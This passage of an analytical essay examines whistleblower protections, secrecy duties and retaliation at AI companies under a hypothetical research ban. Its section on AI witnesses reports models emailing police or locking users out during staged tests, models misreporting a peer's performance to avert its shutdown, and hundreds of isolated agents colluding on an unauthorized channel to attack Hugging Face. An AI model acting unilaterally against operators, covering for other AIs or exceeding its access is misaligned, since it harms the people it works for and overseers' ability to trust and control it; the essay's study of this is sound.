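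The ban makes the most difference where the law protects only reports of illegality. A ban enforced by fines would protect whistleblowers nearly as well as one enforced by prison, because the Californian, British and French laws also cover reports of breaches that are not crimes. The main exception is an American statute, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which applies only if the reported conduct is a federal crime. Under it, anyone who deliberately harms a person's livelihood because that person gave a federal officer truthful information about such a crime faces up to ten years in prison. The statute protects contractors as well as employees. Prosecutors have seldom used it, and it is unlikely to get a whistleblower her job back, but it might deter a manager from retaliating.

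A ban does not change who counts as an employee, what a claimant has to prove or what she can win. An outside evaluator in San Francisco who found the same logs would still have no claim under California's general law. A vague ban would protect whistleblowers less than a clear one, because an employer could argue that nobody had reasonable cause to believe a particular model was illegal.

### What industry says against wider protection

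Companies worry most about losing trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify for protection, many more might use it unfairly against their employers. He said his group wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the laboratories' fear of being "dragged in public or in private". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the July version of the bill, which included contractors, but they also objected to parts of it unrelated to whistleblowing.

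The fear has some basis. A contractor may work for several rival laboratories in a year, and a report about a training method can contain the most valuable information a company owns. But the American laws protect people who tell a manager or the government, not people who tell a competitor. The state can reduce the remaining risk by keeping reports confidential, as Illinois tries to do with its public records exemption. Excluding contractors has a serious drawback, since companies often hire them to test for the dangers a regulator would want to hear about.

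*More on SB 53*, a commentary on Substack, raises a different objection, arguing that the special rules have serious side effects and that California already had significant protection for whistleblowers. The point about existing protection is reasonable for violations of law, which the general statute already covered, but much weaker for dangers that are still lawful, which the statute leaves out. A criminal ban would strengthen the objection by making many of those dangers illegal, so that the general statute would apply to them.

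Employers also fear that a poor performer will make a report to become hard to dismiss. Requiring clear and convincing evidence increases that risk, since a company with a good but imperfect record of the employee's failings may lose. New York's rule on baseless claims offers some defence, but it may also discourage an honest employee with a difficult case, because she could end up paying her employer's lawyers as well as her own.

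### How often retaliation claims succeed

Employees have often lost cases under laws that seemed to offer strong protection. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to administrative judges. Many lost because the Act did not cover, for example, their employer or the kind of misconduct they had reported. SB 53 has several similar limits, including the definition of a covered employee and the threshold of 50 people. British tribunals also reject most of the whistleblowing claims they hear.

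These rates probably make the laws look weaker than they are. Employers tend to settle the strongest claims, so those claims never appear as wins, and the rates also leave out firings that managers decided not to risk. The law has also become clearer since Moberly's study. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant must prove only that the report contributed to the employer's decision, not that the employer meant to retaliate. S. 1792 uses the same test.

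Even so, an engineer deciding whether to report should discount the promised remedy by her chance of getting it. In the earlier example, retaliation would cost her four years' salary, and she did better by reporting under immunity once her chance of punishment for staying silent exceeded 35 per cent. If the law would repay her in full but she had only a 6.5 per cent chance of winning, that threshold would fall only to about 34 per cent. It would fall to 25 per cent if she had an even chance of winning, and to 20 per cent, the figure for a retaliation cost of one year's salary, if she had a 75 per cent chance. She might also go without a salary for several years while the case went on, which is a good reason to prefer laws that let a judge restore her job at the start.

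## Secrecy duties that stand in a whistleblower's way

Laws against retaliation protect the job of an engineer who reports her employer, but the employer may argue that the report itself was unlawful. Three duties of secrecy can bind her at once. Her contract forbids her to disclose company information, and may also forbid her to criticise the company. Trade secret law applies whatever she has signed, and forbids taking or revealing information that is valuable because it is secret. State secrecy law covers information that a government has classified because its release could harm national security.

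| Duty | What it forbids | American penalty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Disclosing company information; sometimes any criticism | Damages, a court order or lost equity | Companies may not use contracts to block reports to certain authorities |
| Trade secret law | Taking or revealing a company's valuable secrets | Damages; up to 10 years in prison | Confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to an official or a lawyer |
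| State secrecy | Giving classified information to anyone without clearance to receive it | Loss of clearance; up to 10 years in prison for many offences | Reports to inspectors general and to congressional intelligence committees |

An exception to one secrecy duty does not remove the others. If an engineer at a defence contractor emails classified training code to a state prosecutor, the trade secret exception may protect her from the contractor, but she may still have committed a crime against the government.

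### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to build highly capable AI responsibly. The company asked him to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement clause. According to the Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the clause banned him from criticising the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would have broken it. If he refused to sign, he stood to lose his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, within 60 days. The shares were worth nearly $2 million, by his estimate about 85 per cent or more of his family's net worth. He did not sign, because he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more.

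Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound him.

Vox published the story in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Leaked documents soon suggested that he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Some departing staff had only a week to sign. OpenAI had also threatened to bar people from the sales where they could sell their shares for cash. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so this threat could put pressure on staff even if OpenAI never cancelled their equity.

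On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

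The agreements may never have been enforceable. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a former employee who signed and later received legal advice that the whole document was probably unenforceable. But even an invalid clause can keep people quiet, since few will risk most of their savings on a lawyer's opinion.

Jacob Coxon had less to lose when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI but criticised that company in the same post.

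In a letter of 1 July 2024, "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers also urged the SEC, the American financial regulator, to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage reports to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. One allegation was that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. In a letter to Altman that August, Grassley (2024) asked how many times employees had requested this consent since 2023 and whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosures. OpenAI maintained that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case.

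### The rule against impeding reports

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule, titled *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the eCFR, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. Once an employee has contacted SEC staff, the staff may talk to them without first asking the company's lawyers.

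A company can violate the SEC's whistleblower protection rule through contract language alone. Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, had 22 departing employees give up their right to SEC rewards, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*. It was the first privately held company to face such a charge, a precedent that matters for privately held AI developers. Its penalty was $225,000, or about $10,000 per agreement, according to PLI's *Another Violation of Whistleblower Protection Rules*. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over agreements with about 148 people, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026). A penalty of about $1,000 per agreement would hardly deter a company from silencing an engineer whose report could shut it down.

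Some lawyers argue that the SEC had no authority to adopt the rule. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) found one decision on the point, in which a federal court in New York rejected the argument.

A bigger obstacle for AI is that the rule covers only securities violations. A secret training run violates securities law only if the company also deceives investors, for example by assuring them that it is obeying a ban. A laboratory whose backers know about the project and approve of it may not be deceiving anyone. Legislators could solve this by writing the same rule for reports to the authority that enforces the ban. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would void any contract term that limits a protected disclosure, and British employment law already does much the same.

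### The trade secret exception

Model weights, training code and even records of failed experiments can be trade secrets. A company can sue for damages, which a court may double if the disclosure was wilful and malicious. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime.

In 2016 Congress adopted an exception to trade secret liability that Senators Leahy and Grassley had proposed. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure made "in confidence" to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The text in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* covers federal, state and local officials. The exception protects contractors and consultants as well as employees, which makes it broader than many laws against retaliation. It also allows a person to disclose a trade secret in a court filing made under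 seal, where the public cannot read it.

Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts. An employer that doesn't cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee, as PolicyRisk explains, but it can still sue for ordinary damages.

Like many whistleblower laws, this exception covers only reports of suspected violations, so a criminal ban would make it much more useful.

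The immunity would still leave gaps. It does not cover disclosures to a journalist, a foreign government or an international inspectorate. It also does not excuse breaking into a computer system, so an engineer can more safely hand over logs from her own project than files from a colleague's locked folder. It applies to trade secret law and does not mention contracts, so her employer might sue for breach of contract instead. She could argue that courts should not enforce a contract that conceals a crime, and she would have a good chance of winning.

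An engineer might have to defend herself in court even if the immunity applies. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the case at the start because it did not yet have enough evidence of his purpose. Because the immunity covers disclosures to lawyers, an engineer can at least get legal advice before deciding what to send to the government.

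### When the work is classified

Employment law helps much less once a government classifies the project. An engineer on classified work needs a security clearance, and if she loses it she can no longer do her job. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Congress has since forbidden agencies to revoke clearances as retaliation, but she must pursue a complaint mainly inside the government. If she sues, the government can ask the judge to exclude evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and her case may fail without it.

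She can still lawfully make a classified report to an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government agency. Employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies can also use a 1998 law to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. At best, Congress would hear of a secret training run within three weeks.

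The weak point in this process is the agency head, who can delay sending a complaint to Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, on legal advice, did not send it to Congress by the deadline, and the committees received it only after a public dispute. An official who had personally approved a forbidden AI project would have a stronger motive to delay.

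Britain is stricter in some ways. The House of Lords held in R v Shayler (2002) that a former intelligence officer charged under the Official Secrets Act 1989 could not argue in his defence that his disclosures were in the public interest. The judges noted that he could have gone to designated officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. Governments have jailed people for revealing weapons programmes, so an engineer has good reason to use an official channel if she can find one the project's leaders do not control.

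### Secret from the moment of creation

Information normally becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data about making or using atomic weapons were "restricted data" unless the government decided that they could safely be published. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because it is secret from the moment it exists. A private physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would immediately hold a state secret.

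The best-known test of this doctrine came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance journalist Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary ban in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly banning it would only restrict the press. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

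Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no higher court ever decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. They still cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent for restricting AI research, because it shows how a government can control dangerous knowledge that originates outside government. The agreement they propose would need an expert body to decide day to day what counts as restricted, and each country would set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries.

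Born-secret rules would affect people who have never worked on a forbidden project. Like Morland, an outside researcher who deduced from public papers that a company had found a prohibited training method could be holding a secret she never agreed to keep. The Progressive case also suggests that such rules would be hard to enforce for AI. By suing, the government confirmed that Morland's article contained something worth hiding. Knowledge of machine learning is also more common than knowledge of bomb-building was, so another researcher would be even more likely to reach the same result independently.

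### When the evidence is also forbidden

A ban on dangerous research can make it a crime to hand over proof that someone is breaking it. Under Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, states must not "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", which includes publishing it, teaching it and facilitating collaboration. Suppose an engineer's company has split a forbidden training run across 40 small sites to hide it from inspectors. Her best evidence is the code that coordinates the sites, which is also a working example of the prohibited method. If her country copied Article VIII into its criminal law word for word, emailing that code to an inspector might count as sharing prohibited research.

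Article X of the draft, however, would protect people from criminal and civil action if they report credible information in good faith to the international body or to a member state. Together, the two articles probably protect the engineer. But Article VIII contains no exception for reports, and each country would have to write its own statutes. If a legislature passed the research ban before the whistleblower rules, she would be at risk in the meantime.

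In Britain, a whistleblower could also lose her job protection, because employment law does not protect a disclosure if making it is an offence. An American engineer who gave controlled technology to a foreign inspector without an export licence could face a further charge. The rule on "deemed exports" can require a licence for sharing such technology with a foreign national, even if neither person leaves the United States.

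One solution is for a whistleblower to report that the project exists and leave out how it works. This is often enough when the law limits training compute. Inspectors need only the numbers of parameters and training tokens to check whether a run exceeds the limit, and a rival would learn very little from them about how to build the model. If the whistleblower adds the site's address, inspectors can collect the code themselves. The approach works badly for forbidden research. If she reports that a colleague has found a way to train models with a fifth of the usual compute, nobody can judge the claim without seeing the method.

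Legislators could instead let her give everything to a small group of recipients who have passed security checks and work in secure offices. The staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already face criminal penalties for leaks. AI inspectors would also need the expertise to understand the code, and many people with that expertise work for the companies under inspection or their rivals. The draft agreement would also require its technical body to pass all the information it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments so that each could check compliance for itself. An engineer's description of a forbidden method would then reach the two governments best placed to use it.

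The third option is an express exemption in the statute for anyone who gives prohibited material in confidence to the enforcing authority or to a lawyer in order to report a violation. The trade secret immunity is a good model. Once the engineer has raised the exemption, prosecutors should have to disprove it. The British law on child abuse image generators instead requires the accused to prove the defence. A thief caught with the code might claim that he was on his way to the authorities, but a court could ask whether he had contacted them or their lawyers, and whom else he had contacted.

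The exemption is the most important of the three because the other two do not protect an engineer who makes a mistake, such as including a technical detail she should have left out or sending the file to an official who lacks the right clearance. But the exemption does not keep the method from spreading after she reports it, so cleared recipients are still necessary. A sensible procedure would be for her to send only the basic facts at first, and for a cleared inspector to ask for the code if needed.

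### How far the case for secrecy goes

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying for the training, and may be able to remove its safeguards. The company cannot get the copy back. Instructions for bypassing a model's protections, or test results showing how it could help someone make a biological weapon, are also dangerous if they reach people who would misuse them.

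Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected to the 2024 open letter on the right to warn. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he called its request to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argued that AI researchers had long been free to discuss the danger of extinction in public because their employers trusted them not to leak. If that trust broke down, companies might tell their safety staff less.

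His argument is strong against publishing a training method or a model's weights, but much weaker against reporting confidentially to a regulator. The signatories themselves accepted that people should first use an adequate confidential process if one exists. The argument doesn't support OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism, since a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work.

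Concern about theft can lead an employee to speak up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he wrote a memo warning that the company was not protecting its weights and algorithms well enough from foreign spies, and received an official warning after sharing it with the board. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for leaking information. He says the company told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again, though this is only his side of the story. Secrecy rules can make secrets less safe if they stop staff from telling directors about weak security.

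Even so, the fear of spying is reasonable. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If the allegation is true, no whistleblower exemption should cover that conduct. But companies also decide which disclosures to treat as leaks. After OpenAI dismissed safety staff in 2026 over alleged leaks, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

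Governments have similar reasons for secrecy, and some of their own. An enemy that knows how a military AI system chooses targets may learn to deceive it, and a detailed report on a rival's secret laboratory can expose the spy who supplied the information. These are reasons to limit who may read a report and how much technical detail it contains, but they do not justify hiding a forbidden project from inspectors the government has agreed to admit, who cannot ask to see a project unless they know it exists.

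## Pressure and counter-measures inside companies

A company that wants to hide prohibited AI work can put pressure on the people who know about it, or arrange the work so that few people learn anything worth reporting. In the five-step argument, pressure makes insiders less willing to report (step 3) and less able to do so without ruining themselves (step 4). Arranging the work this way mainly reduces the number of people who know what it is (step 2). Honest companies also dismiss staff and protect their secrets, so neither practice is proof of a crime by itself.

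### What happens to people who report

In the fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, most employees whose names became public lost their jobs or responsibilities. Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe also found, in *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), that about two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or retired under pressure. Similar proportions said they were monitored more closely at work, avoided by colleagues and blacklisted in their field.

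Those figures are probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because the people who suffer most are the easiest for researchers to find. In a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, only about a third of those identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. But federal employees are unusually hard to dismiss. Rothschild and Miethe also found that retaliation was harshest when the information was significant, as it would be in a report that could send a company's leaders to prison.

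The harm can also be psychological. Peter van der Velden and colleagues surveyed 27 Dutch whistleblowers in 2019 and found that about 85 per cent had severe anxiety, depression, distrust, trouble sleeping or similar problems. The sample is tiny, and some participants may have had these problems before they reported anything.

Blacklisting is a particular concern in AI because so few companies do frontier work. A former manager can end an application with one phone call that leaves no record. The best-known critics have still done well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, founded a research group, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, started an investment fund. A blacklisted data-centre technician would not have that kind of reputation to help them earn a living.

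Legal threats can harm a whistleblower long before a case reaches a judge. Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, reported its manipulated quality checks to a state regulator and later spoke to a journalist. The company's lawyers threatened him, private investigators followed him, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Companies can also put pressure on outsiders in whom an insider might confide. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode accused OpenAI of intimidation after it served him with a subpoena in its litigation with Elon Musk (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He said the company demanded his private messages with former OpenAI employees, among others. OpenAI defended the subpoena as an ordinary part of the case, but anyone at the company who had written to Calvin had reason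 to be nervous.

Many people stay silent out of loyalty to colleagues or deference, even when nobody threatens them. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter asked 149 students to write to friends recommending a distressing study of sensory deprivation, and left forms in the room for reporting him to an ethics committee. About 77 per cent wrote the letter and 9 per cent reported him. When the researchers described the situation to other students, 65 per cent predicted they would report him. AI employees who say they would expose a secret project may be just as wrong about what they would do.

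### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

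On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about security concerns over Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

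According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, the team found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nolan notes that OpenAI had already let both METR and Redwood in for six days after the Hugging Face attack.

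OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. A week later, each published an account of what the company had told them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes |
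| Balesni | He spoke "too much" to outside safety organisations | He was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three denied giving The Information its story and denied any improper dealings with METR. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

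The company replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not describe the violations or connect them with METR or Hugging Face.

Critics found the timing of the dismissals suspicious. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days earlier. The accord's voluntary commitments included working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

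On 29 October Representative Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Sam Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the warning failed for reasons other than retaliation.

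OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors in November, so the three researchers' worst fear about METR did not come true. However, the agreed scope of the work would still allow the narrower access they had predicted.

The published evidence does not settle who is right. People use disappearing messages both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy. OpenAI's silence about the details counts somewhat against the company, although employers often say little about dismissals for legal reasons. Colleagues who know no more than the public may conclude that talking to an outside evaluator is dangerous, which would make them more cautious even if the company's account is entirely true.

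The three would probably have no whistleblower claim even if their account is true. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law covering disclosures to an outside safety organisation. He thought the law probably should not cover them, and withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

### When the employer gives another reason

OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president in charge of product policy, in January 2026 raises a different problem. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, a reason that had nothing to do with information. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). She had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, doubting that the company could reliably block child-exploitation material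 or keep minors away from adult content. OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Sayidali and colleagues note that she lost her job within weeks of objecting, and that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, especially for safety staff, whose job is to raise concerns. Suppose 80 of the 100 people on a safety team raise a concern in a given year, and their employer dismisses five of the 100 for unrelated reasons. On average, four of those five will have raised a concern. Other staff and members of an advisory council also opposed adult mode, so a court would want to know whether they kept their jobs.

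Comparing similar cases would provide the best evidence. If OpenAI had only reprimanded other managers it investigated for the same conduct, Beiermeister's case would look much stronger. The three researchers' case would also look much stronger if dozens of engineers used disappearing messages and the company checked only the phones of people who dealt with evaluators. But the employer holds those records, and a former employee usually has to sue to see them.

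Strict secrecy rules make retaliation easier to disguise. Where every document is confidential and most people occasionally break a rule, a manager who wants to remove a critic can usually find a genuine violation. Dismissing the critic for it is still retaliation if the company would have overlooked the same violation by someone else. Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 had some of these features. OpenAI accused him of leaking a document that he described as harmless brainstorming notes. According to his account in thezvi, before his dismissal interviewers also asked him about his team's "loyalty" to the company.

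A company can also weaken its critics by moving them. In 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a single head of research and safety, and its head of safety systems left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The company had already dissolved three earlier safety or alignment groups: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics replied that the staff would have less independence and less power to delay a product. Both could be true, but on a prohibited project, an engineer in such a structure would have to take her concern to the manager responsible for finishing the model, and no employment law treats a new reporting line as retaliation unless she can show that it harmed her.

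### Arranging the work so that fewer people know

The other approach is to leave staff with little to report. Each of the usual measures costs a project speed, talent or both.

| Measure | What it attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Knowledge of the project (step 2) | Mistakes where the parts meet |
| Restricting access | Knowledge and proof (steps 2 and 5) | Fewer people to find faults |
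| Monitoring staff | Safe reporting (step 4) | Resentment and resignations |
| Choosing loyal staff | Willingness to report (step 3) | A very small pool of talent |
| Moving abroad | Clear illegality and enforcement (steps 1 and 5) | Lost staff, delay and harder access to chips |

The physicist Richard Feynman described how compartmentalization slowed work on the Manhattan Project. A group of young technicians at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose, and completed three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what they were working on, they started inventing better methods, worked nights without supervision and completed nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. This is one man's recollection, and some of the improvement came from practice, but AI research depends at least as much as those calculations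 did on people who understand the goal and notice when a result looks wrong.

Restricting access has a similar drawback, since engineers cannot correct code or test results they cannot see. It also deprives a potential whistleblower of documents, leaving her with only her testimony to offer an inspector. However, investigators can use the access list to identify everyone worth interviewing.

Monitoring can discourage a report even if nobody reads the messages, as long as staff think somebody might. But it may also lead researchers with other job offers to leave, and it can backfire among those who stay. Chase Thiel and colleagues found in *Stripped of Agency* that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct.

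A leader who hires only loyal people soon runs short of them. Suppose 500 people in the world have the skills a frontier project most needs, one in ten would join an illegal project, and the leader trusts half of those. That leaves only 25 candidates, who will probably also be less likely than other researchers to tell the leader that an idea is bad.

If a company moves the work to a country without a ban, the work is lawful there, and an engineer may have no crime to report and no local authority to report to. But the move also creates witnesses, because the researchers who refuse to relocate know which of their colleagues did.

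The loss of speed partly cancels the gain in secrecy. The leak rate estimated earlier for AI staff was 0.5 per cent per person per year, which may well be too high for a criminal project. At that rate, Grimes's formula gives a 65 per cent chance of a leak within two years if 150 people know the secret. Cutting the number to 30 lowers the chance to 24 per cent. But if the divided project takes twice as long, the chance rises to 43 per cent, and inspectors have two more years to notice the chips.

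### When AI systems do the research

Automation is the exception because it can make a project both smaller and faster. If ten people supervise AI agents that do the work of the other 140, the chance of a leak within two years is about 9 per cent, assuming the same leak rate per person. If the agents also halve the time needed, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. A leader would not have to deceive a large staff, monitor their phones or buy their loyalty.

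The AI agents would hold a great deal of evidence. An engineer on a project split into parts may see only one of them, but an agent that plans experiments has to read the code, the results and management's instructions. Its working records can show what the developers asked for and when. Investigators who seized those records might learn more from them than from any single employee. But they first need a reason to search, which employees used to provide.

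### Would an AI report its developer?

Some AI models have reported apparent crimes without anyone asking them to. In May 2025 Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 4. When testers staged serious wrongdoing, gave the model the tools to act and told it to be bold, it frequently locked users out of computer systems or emailed the police and the press. In one test it sent American regulators what looked like evidence of a faked drug trial.

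Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave models ordinary office tasks with signs of misconduct among the files. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complicated or when the model had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A secret developer would give its agents complicated tasks and detailed procedures anyway, and would be unlikely to encourage them to act morally.

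Models also report things that are not crimes. When Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025, its researchers found models trying to expose plainly harmless acts staged as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets.

Findings from 2026 give further reason for doubt. Yujin Potter and colleagues found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models sometimes misreported another AI's performance to save it from being shut down. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Neither case tested whether an agent would report a crime by its developers, but agents that cover for one another or join one another in an attack may not be reliable witnesses.

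Supporters of reporting by AI systems can argue that it would replace the human witnesses lost to automation. AI agents also have no shares to lose or family to support, which strengthens the proposal by Baker and colleagues to train models to report violations.

There are serious objections to having AI agents report their operators to inspectors. If agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and one task in a million led to a mistaken report, inspectors would receive about 3,650 false reports a year. If there were also 20 true ones, only about half of one per cent of reports would be true. Someone could also plant forged documents where a rival's agents would find them. And a model trained to act against its operators whenever it judges them to be criminals is harder to control, which is what supporters of a superintelligence ban fear.

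In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders. For now, it asks Claude to basically rule out doing so without authorisation, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude may still object openly and refuse to take part.

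A more modest rule would require models to refuse prohibited work, keep an accurate record and answer truthfully when an authorised inspector questions them. This would avoid most false reports, since the inspector chooses when to ask. It would also work better than human interviews in one respect, because inspectors could put the same question to a thousand copies of a model in different ways. They would have to check that they were questioning the model that had done the work, and that nobody had retrained it since.

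### The case for strong internal security

A ban would make some of these measures more necessary. If one thief can copy a model's weights, security at lawful laboratories helps stop prohibited systems from spreading. OpenAI had particular cause for alarm in the autumn of 2026, because police had arrested one of its engineers over the alleged bugging of a meeting room only weeks before it dismissed the three researchers. An employer that discovers private, self-deleting conversations about its model designs has to investigate them, no matter who the employee is talking to.

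Inspectors therefore learn little from a company's secrecy. If every guilty company restricts access to its work and 80 per cent of innocent ones do too, restricted access is only 1.25 times as likely at a guilty company as at an innocent one. Finding it would raise a 2 per cent chance of guilt to about 2.5 per cent. Rules that punished secrecy itself would mostly hit honest companies and make theft easier.

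### Records, evaluators and the burden of proof

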